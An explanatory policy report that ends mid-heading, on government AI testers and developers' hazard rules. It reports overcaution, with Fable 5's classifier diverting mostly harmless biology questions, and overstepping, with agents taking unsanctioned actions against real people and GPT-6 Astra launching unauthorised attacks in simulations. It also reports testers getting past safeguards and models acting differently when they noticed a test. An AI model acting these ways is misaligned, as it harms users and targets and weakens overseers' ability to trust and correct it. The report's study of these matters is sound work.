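# Do government AI safety institutes lend public authority to developers' hazard judgments?

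## Who tests AI models for governments, and what do developers decide for themselves?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, limit what those models will help people do. For example, a model that explains how a vaccine works will usually refuse to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The companies set most of these limits themselves, in biology, nuclear matters and cyber security, and the limits affect people all over the world. Governments take part mainly by testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models, often before public release, and report their findings to the developers. Several US security agencies also take part.

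A developer makes a *hazard judgment* when it decides that an ability is dangerous and chooses how far to restrict it and for whom. The resulting restriction is a *hazard rule*, such as a refusal, a filter, or a list of people with access. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

### What goes into a hazard judgment

A developer has to find a dangerous ability before it can do anything about it. Language models learn to give laboratory advice from training on large amounts of text, without anyone programming them to, and people discover the ability by testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and drawing on tests of more than 30 systems, shows how this works in biology. AISI wrote two sets of over 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or comparable experience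 scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and models overtook the biologists early in 2024. In another experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, a way of producing live virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

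The second experiment is more relevant to danger, because a model that makes novices competent gives the skill to many more people, while a model that matches an expert adds little to what the expert can already do. But the novices only wrote instructions, and writing a feasible protocol is still some way from producing a virus in the lab.

AISI found that models completed apprentice-level cyber security tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete a cyber security task normally requiring ten years of human experience. In April 2026, the UK technology secretary said AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had shown that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

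Measurements like these don't establish whether an ability is dangerous enough to restrict. The same skill can help a thief find a flaw to exploit or an engineer find one to repair. At present, the developer decides how much help is too much.

The developer then decides how much to block. Suppose one user asks why a virus will not grow in her cell culture, and another pastes in part of a web server's code and asks the model to find the flaw and write a short program to prove it exists. Vaccine researchers and professional security testers routinely ask such things, but someone preparing a weapon or a break-in might ask them too, possibly in the same words.

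Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they can add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen the request and the answer. A typical classifier scores how dangerous the exchange looks, and the system blocks anything above a cut-off the developer has picked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people a day ask about growing viruses and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else will block about 10,000 harmless requests, known as *false positives*. The developer could raise the cut-off until the classifier stops only 0.1% of the harmless requests. That would spare about 9,000 people, but perhaps four dangerous requests would get through instead of one. Developers face this kind of choice with any imperfect classifier. Test scores can't determine which setting is better, because that depends on how bad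 one success would be and how much the blocked research is worth.

The developer also has to decide how hard its safeguards should be to get around. The AI Security Institute found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

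A virologist blocked by a classifier has no good way to prove who she is in a chat window. *Trusted access* programmes address this by vetting users and giving those who pass a model with fewer restrictions. A security tester might get a version that writes a program that demonstrates a flaw, and a virologist might get one that answers questions about cell culture. The developer decides what counts as proof, and whether a laboratory in Jakarta qualifies on the same terms as one in Boston. For a scientist with an unusual employer, these decisions can matter more than the classifier's cut-off.

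Government testers work on all three parts. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes sets of cyber requests that its staff sort into harmful or harmless "on balance" to inform developers' refusal policies. It also includes "differential access" schemes that would favour defenders over attackers.

A US company's hazard rule applies to users abroad because customers usually do not receive a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a service that the developer controls, and the classifier is part of that service, so a researcher in Nairobi gets the same refusal as one in California. A company could write a separate rule for each country, but users can disguise where they are, and pathogens and cyber-attacks cross borders, so a loose rule in one place would weaken a strict one everywhere else. Users abroad therefore live under rules that their own governments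 had no say in.

Open-weight models are the main limit on this reach. Anyone can download them, and users who run them on their own machines can remove the safeguards. AISI's report, citing external data, put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If the gap stays that size, a hazard rule on a closed model mostly delays access to dangerous capabilities.

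### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. The heads of three companies whose models AISI later tested had therefore helped persuade the government that it needed the institute.

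The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the narrower scope could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

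These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hogarth has a point, because AISI was testing models in security-related fields from November 2023, well before the name change. The announcement narrowed the remit that had been open to the institute under its old name, though it still studies topics such as political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a ministry. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). At the end of November, the AISI web page carrying its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still named the old department.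 In mid-2026 AISI reported that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

AISI's funding comes without regulatory power. It does not license models, and a developer does not need its approval to release one. UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, says the findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions to the companies. In practice, companies also decide who gets access to unreleased models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get both of the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before release. He offered this as a sign of British standing, which it is, but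 it also shows how much access depends on a company's willingness to share. A letter that UK Parliament published in September 2026 asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and gave it its present mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change partly by complaining that his predecessors had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the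 guise of national security".

The statement made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that threaten national security. The examples were cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. CAISI was also to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last task makes CAISI an advocate for the industry abroad as well as a tester of its products, and AISI's published aims include nothing quite like it.

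In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) described a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. A March presentation by NIST (2026) supports his account of the priorities. It listed five areas of focus for CAISI, three of which were spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI win adoption abroad, and tracking competition with China. But CAISI kept testing models, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

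In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By November, CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This change is much less informative than the previous one, because the list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses "CAISI" because it is simpler and appears on most of the relevant documents and agreements.

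ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. The same report compares CAISI with the federal agency for road safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI can run the equivalent of crash tests but has no power to set binding standards, and like AISI it does not license models. It writes guidance. In December 2026, NIST was taking public comments on a CAISI draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

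CAISI's place in government is also not very secure. A secretary gave it a new mission by announcement, and a later one could do the same. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would require by law a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, which would make the center harder for a future secretary to abolish.

### The other US bodies

CAISI's mandate tells it to work with the defence, energy and intelligence parts of the government, and with other bureaus of the Commerce Department. Four bodies come up repeatedly:

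- The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows both the attacking and the defending side of cyber security.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear stockpile and has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether an answer about weapons is dangerous.
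- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology with military uses, including advanced chips.

The export-control bureau can refuse a licence, and a company that ignores the refusal breaks the law. CAISI belongs to the same department, but ignoring its findings is not in itself illegal.

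### Two questions to keep apart

Suppose AISI finds a way past a developer's biology filter, the developer tightens the filter in response, and researchers in forty countries lose answers they used to get. The tighter rule's character depends on whether it is still an ordinary product decision, or whether the state has shaped, backed or relied on it so heavily that the people it binds can demand what they would demand of a public rule, such as published reasons and a way to appeal. A separate question, about the rule's legitimacy, is whether anyone was entitled to impose it on those researchers.

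Whether a rule is public is a separate question from whether it is legitimate. If officials privately pressure a company until it blocks a topic, the resulting rule is public in character and may well be illegitimate. A laboratory supplier that refuses to sell a dangerous sample to a stranger acts privately, and hardly anyone doubts its right to refuse. Proof that AISI or CAISI helped shape a rule therefore bears only on whether the rule is public. Their involvement may even make legitimacy harder to establish, because a rule backed by the state needs more justification than a company's own.

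## What happens in a government test before release?

*Pre-deployment testing* examines a model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. A government test begins with an agreement between the developer and the testers and ends with a private report, which the testers sometimes follow with a public one. Each side makes some of the decisions, and who decides what affects how far the resulting hazard rule is the state's work.

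### The agreement

CAISI signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both were memoranda of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the main terms. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release and work with the companies on ways to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK's AISI.

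On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums.

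The stated purposes of testing changed along with CAISI's mission. NIST presented the 2024 testing as a way to advance safe and trustworthy AI, while one aim of the 2026 agreements was to give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". The new agreements support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group convened by CAISI and made up of national security specialists from several agencies. A developer that shows a model to CAISI may therefore also be showing it to the security agencies.

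NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations doesn't show how many models CAISI examined before release. The agreements also cover assessments after release, and CAISI can evaluate one model several times.

AISI also depends on voluntary access because it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI said it could not test every model and chose which to test by estimated risk, based on how much computing power went into training and how accessible the model would be. The developer still decides whether the test happens. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing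 body*, described as a first for an Anthropic model.

### Access to the model

When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers cannot see what it could have done. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. The helpful-only version's abilities matter because an attacker who gets past the public version's safeguards can end up with something close to it.

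In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, AISI said it also needed to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and see the developer's internal results. It wanted guarantees that the developer would not log the tests, since a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. AISI in turn protects the company's secrets, for example by giving each developer and each pre-release test a code name.

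The developer decides how much access government testers get, and that limits what they can conclude. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it often could not fine-tune the models it tested, and that it might be underestimating their abilities partly for this reason. OpenAI went further in 2025. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations.

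### Measuring cyber abilities

AISI's staff choose the tests. The 2024 post described a pilot system with three levels of effort, which AISI called its "ideal end state". Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases require outside experts, and sometimes experiments with human volunteers, which can take several more weeks.

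The developer's release date limits how much testing is possible. To save time, AISI's researchers write and review their experiments, and even draft the report, before they receive the model. This *preregistration* also makes it harder to pick a convenient headline after seeing the results.

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is an example of what such tests produce. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of experiment. In one kind, called capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

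These tasks test skills one at a time, while a real attack combines many of them. AISI therefore also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

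Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also expected the model to score better with a larger computing budget. AISI advised organisations that might face such attacks to take basic precautions, such as installing security updates. It made no recommendation in the post about whether Anthropic should release the model, or to whom.

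Ten attempts is a small sample, and by a standard calculation three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and it solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had solved that range before, and it made AISI's published account of what Mythos Preview could not do out of date within about a month.

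AISI's estimates of the overall trend have also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported.

AISI has since built harder tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a company network that AISI designed with security in mind and without a deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models solved the test. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards and warned that the results did not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards working.

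Developers can make quite different release decisions about models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's cyber ranges, and sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that it matched Mythos Preview on various cyber tests. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, while OpenAI prepared GPT-5.5 for public use. The companies may have had good reasons to differ, since they had different safeguards and customers, but AISI's measurements did not settle the release decision for either of them.

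The tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It could resume most of the work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

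### Measuring biological abilities

AISI's main published evidence on biology is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools results from many models without naming them. Readers can follow the trend but can't match a score to a particular company's hazard rule.

Some of the tests compare models with experts. On general question sets, the best models beat people with biology doctorates by about 60%. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also asked what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. These questions matter because they test practical knowledge that is hard to get from a textbook. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions of this kind, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. AISI also showed models photographs that a struggling beginner might send, such as one of a petri dish. In mid-2025, models outperformed experts on these questions for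 the first time.

Other AI systems graded many of the answers. AISI calibrates such graders against human experts' scores, and it had some of the AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check that its scoring made sense.

The experiment on viral recovery protocols compared novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet. The result, 4.7, is an odds ratio, so it does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in five of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply that about 54% of the group with a model did. If only one in twenty had, it would imply about 20%. A developer deciding how much to block would want to know which is closer to the truth.

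AISI also reported early laboratory findings that novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This suggests that the model helped, but the heavier users may also have been more determined or more able to begin with.

### Trying the safeguards

Testers also pose as attackers and try to make the protected version of a model answer requests that it should refuse. In AISI's tests, the developer's own policy determines which requests those are. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, it looked for misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". AISI was checking how well OpenAI enforced its hazard rule and did not assess the rule itself. Government agencies also advise on what a classifier should block, but they can find a way around a safeguard without judging whether it restricts the right things.

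The 40-fold rise in effort that AISI measured between two models' safeguards was for biology, where its experts needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Progress has been slower outside biology, and some recent models remained easy to attack. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In one dataset, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

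A successful attack in these tests wouldn't necessarily give an attacker useful help. AISI counted how often the model complied with harmful requests, and cautioned that this measure doesn't capture whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them.

### The private report and the fixes

The testers report their findings to the developer, ideally before release. The developer then chooses what to change.

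OpenAI's account of its work with AISI in 2025 gives the most detail about this stage. From May to August, while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further. AISI then tested the safeguards again. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

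OpenAI retrained classifiers in response to AISI's findings, so AISI affected the restrictions that users met. Retraining may also have changed how many harmless questions the classifiers blocked, but OpenAI published no figures on this. A tester who looks only for dangerous requests that get past a developer's safeguards will tend to give the developer reasons to tighten them and few to loosen them.

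In its work with OpenAI that July, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker impersonate a user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Repairs like these protect customers from hackers and don't restrict what anyone may ask, so they raise few questions about public authority.

Testers don't always get to check the final product. AISI found a general way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI then made several updates. The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. No rule required OpenAI to wait for another test.

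### What the public sees

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of its results. It withholds commercial secrets and information that bears on national security. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and a developer that had seen a test could train its model to pass it.

Between January and October 2026, the results AISI published on its website for named commercial models concerned cyber abilities or the models' own conduct. Its two posts on biology that year dealt with open models of proteins and with rebuilding published biological AI tools. Outsiders therefore have much more information for judging a cyber restriction than a biological one.

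AISI does publish findings that a developer might dislike. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers switched off. In simulations, the model carried out attacks that nobody had authorised, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI published the post on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

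### Does passing a test mean that a model is safe?

AISI says that it doesn't lend public authority to developers' hazard judgments. In its 2024 description of its approach, it wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate, and said that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Later that year it called the science "too nascent" for a test to work as a certificate. In October 2026, it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was still "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

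NIST included no such disclaimer in its 2024 and 2026 announcements of CAISI's agreements. But it did not mention certifying or approving models either, and in 2026 it described the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

The testers have a good technical reason for caution, because a model that fails to complete an attack may still be capable of it. The testers may not have found the right instructions or given it enough computing time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A model might also do badly on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models had planned to underperform and found none, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and behaved differently.

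Yet AISI has also suggested that its tests can reassure people. In the post where it ruled out certification, it wrote that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent, and that they support public confidence. A developer that mentions AISI's tests to reassure its customers is, to some extent, using them as AISI intended.

### How developers cite the testers

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model. This long document describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Two cards from September 2026 cite outside testers in somewhat different ways.

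Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents the main hazard judgments as the company's own. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model. On a separate risk, that AI might speed up AI research, Anthropic wrote that METR, a private non-profit tester, had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers learn that METR's findings fit Anthropic's conclusion before they learn what the findings were, though Anthropic does not claim in this phrase that METR approved the release.

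OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a safety overview that names no government tester. There, OpenAI reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability under OpenAI's own framework, and it based the case for release mainly on its own protections and tests. The card later covers AISI's work in two labelled sections, one on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and one on how easily people can monitor it. The alignment section is next to one on tests by Apollo Research, a private organisation. This arrangement presents AISI as one of several outside evaluators and keeps its findings separate from OpenAI's, so it is closer to reporting a finding than to implying approval.

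A drawback of the arrangement is that someone who read only OpenAI's overview would have formed a more favourable impression of Astra than someone who also read AISI's post. OpenAI wrote in the overview that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at respecting security boundaries. In simulations published later that month, AISI found more unauthorised attacks from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can be right, because the tests covered different situations and AISI had turned off the classifiers.

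Launch posts are shorter and leave more room for suggestion. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use", which is the company's judgment alone. It also said that Anthropic would deploy the less restricted Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government", through a programme for selected cyber defenders. A reader could easily take that phrase as a sign of official approval, although it reports no finding. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributed general release to the company's own safeguards.

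Developers openly say they want testing to build trust. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that outside expert analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". After Microsoft signed its agreement with CAISI, its employee Natasha Crampton called rigorous testing essential to "building trust and confidence" in advanced AI, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Neither company claimed that a government had certified its models. But a customer who hears that government experts tested a model, and never reads AISI's disclaimers, may assume that it passed.

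## How do government agencies help write the rules on biology, nuclear and cyber topics?

When AISI looks for a way past a biology filter, it checks how well a developer enforces a rule that the developer wrote. Agencies can also influence what the rule contains. Suppose a company is deciding which questions about growing viruses its model should answer. A government could take part in at least five ways, listed here from the least involvement to the most:

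- General advice: officials describe the threat, and the company works out what to block.
- Expert review of a list: the company drafts a list of blocked topics, and government scientists comment on it.
- Supplying criteria: an agency writes down the signs that separate a dangerous question from a harmless one, and the company builds them into its classifier.
- Joint design: the agency also helps to test and correct the classifier.
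- Government selection of users: officials choose or approve the people who get a less restricted model.

Officials who select users may have no say over what the classifier blocks. Selection still ranks at the top of the scale because those officials decide who is exempt from the rule.

An agency can rank high on the scale without having made the hardest choice, which is how much legitimate research to give up. It may know better than any company which steps in making a weapon are difficult, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many vaccine researchers it is worth blocking to stop one attacker. For each case, it helps to ask whether the agency supplied only facts or also helped make that choice.

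### The nuclear classifier

The clearest case of joint design is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's national laboratories, and announced it in August 2025.

The work began as testing in April 2024, when NNSA's experts started checking whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The experts later tested a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

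After a year of these tests, Anthropic and NNSA started work on a safeguard. NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They wrote test prompts, some concerning and some benign, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency checked the labels for errors, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

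NNSA had to keep some information classified, so it prepared its list of indicators at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it generated artificial prompts from NNSA's examples instead of showing the agency real conversations. Each side therefore took something on trust. Anthropic had the indicators but presumably not all the secret knowledge behind them, and NNSA checked the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic published neither the indicators nor the prompts with its announcement, so outsiders can't check them.

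The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it looks. The three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 300 prompts were concerning, which leaves only about 80 benign ones. Zero errors in 80 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%. In real use, benign conversations are probably far more common than concerning ones. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear conversations were about building a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven flags would be mistakes.

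When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, as events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous test questions from Anthropic's own staff, who did not know it was running.

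Anthropic described this first version as an experimental way to monitor for misuse. It did not say that a flag would stop the model from answering. A student whom the classifier wrongly flagged may have had her conversation reviewed but still received the model's help.

NNSA probably contributed judgment as well as facts. Whether an answer would help someone build a weapon is a factual question, and NNSA is much better placed than Anthropic to answer it. But calling a conversation "concerning" also means deciding how much help is too much, and NNSA took part in that decision when it wrote the indicators and checked the labels. Anthropic did not say who chose the cut-off score, which determines how many students the classifier flags in order to catch one more potential weapon-maker. Anthropic itself said publicly that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance".

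Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, and hoped that other developers would follow its example and build similar safeguards with NNSA. Adoption was voluntary, but if most large developers took part, one US agency's indicators would help determine which nuclear conversations are flagged across the industry. A user wrongly flagged by one company might then be flagged by its competitors too.

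### The rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier

Government agencies are much less visible in the history of Anthropic's biology rules. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a *fallback*. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers.

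Anthropic had expected frustration. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to accept many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It could instead have delayed the model by weeks or months to refine the classifier, which would have spared biologists the fallbacks but made everyone else wait.

The classifier learns from a *constitution*, a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. To change what the classifier blocks, Anthropic's staff rewrite the rules, retrain the classifier on new examples that follow them, and check that it still stops dangerous requests. Most of the judgment about which biology content is hazardous is therefore in the constitution, so an agency that wanted to influence what the classifier blocks would do best to influence that text.

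Anthropic announced a revised constitution on 7 August 2026. The first version of the classifier blocked requests that were very likely harmless in case some were not. The revision narrowed this safety margin by describing harmless uses in detail, so Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

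That figure also shows how broad the original rule was. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally stop harmful requests and dual-use research requests, which could serve good or harmful ends. If it does, most of the fallbacks that disappeared must have come from harmless questions, so by Anthropic's later standard, the large majority of requests that the first classifier diverted were safe to answer. The company did not publish how many harmless requests the new version still blocks, or whether it misses more dangerous ones.

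Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gave two examples of why these fields are hard to separate from weapons work. Scientists making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Blocking such work prevents a lot of valuable research, at least on this model.

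For the revision, Anthropic asked for feedback from "a diverse range of experts" inside and outside the company. It did not name them or say whether any worked for a government. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with some of its early safeguards and with classifier data, and that their findings had led to changes. It did not say in the August 2026 post whether any agency had read the new constitution.

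The only official source Anthropic cited in the post was the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This factual claim about the threat gives a company a reason to be careful, but no guidance on whether its model should answer a toxicologist's question. The published evidence suggests that Anthropic itself decided how much help with research to give up.

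### The biology access programme

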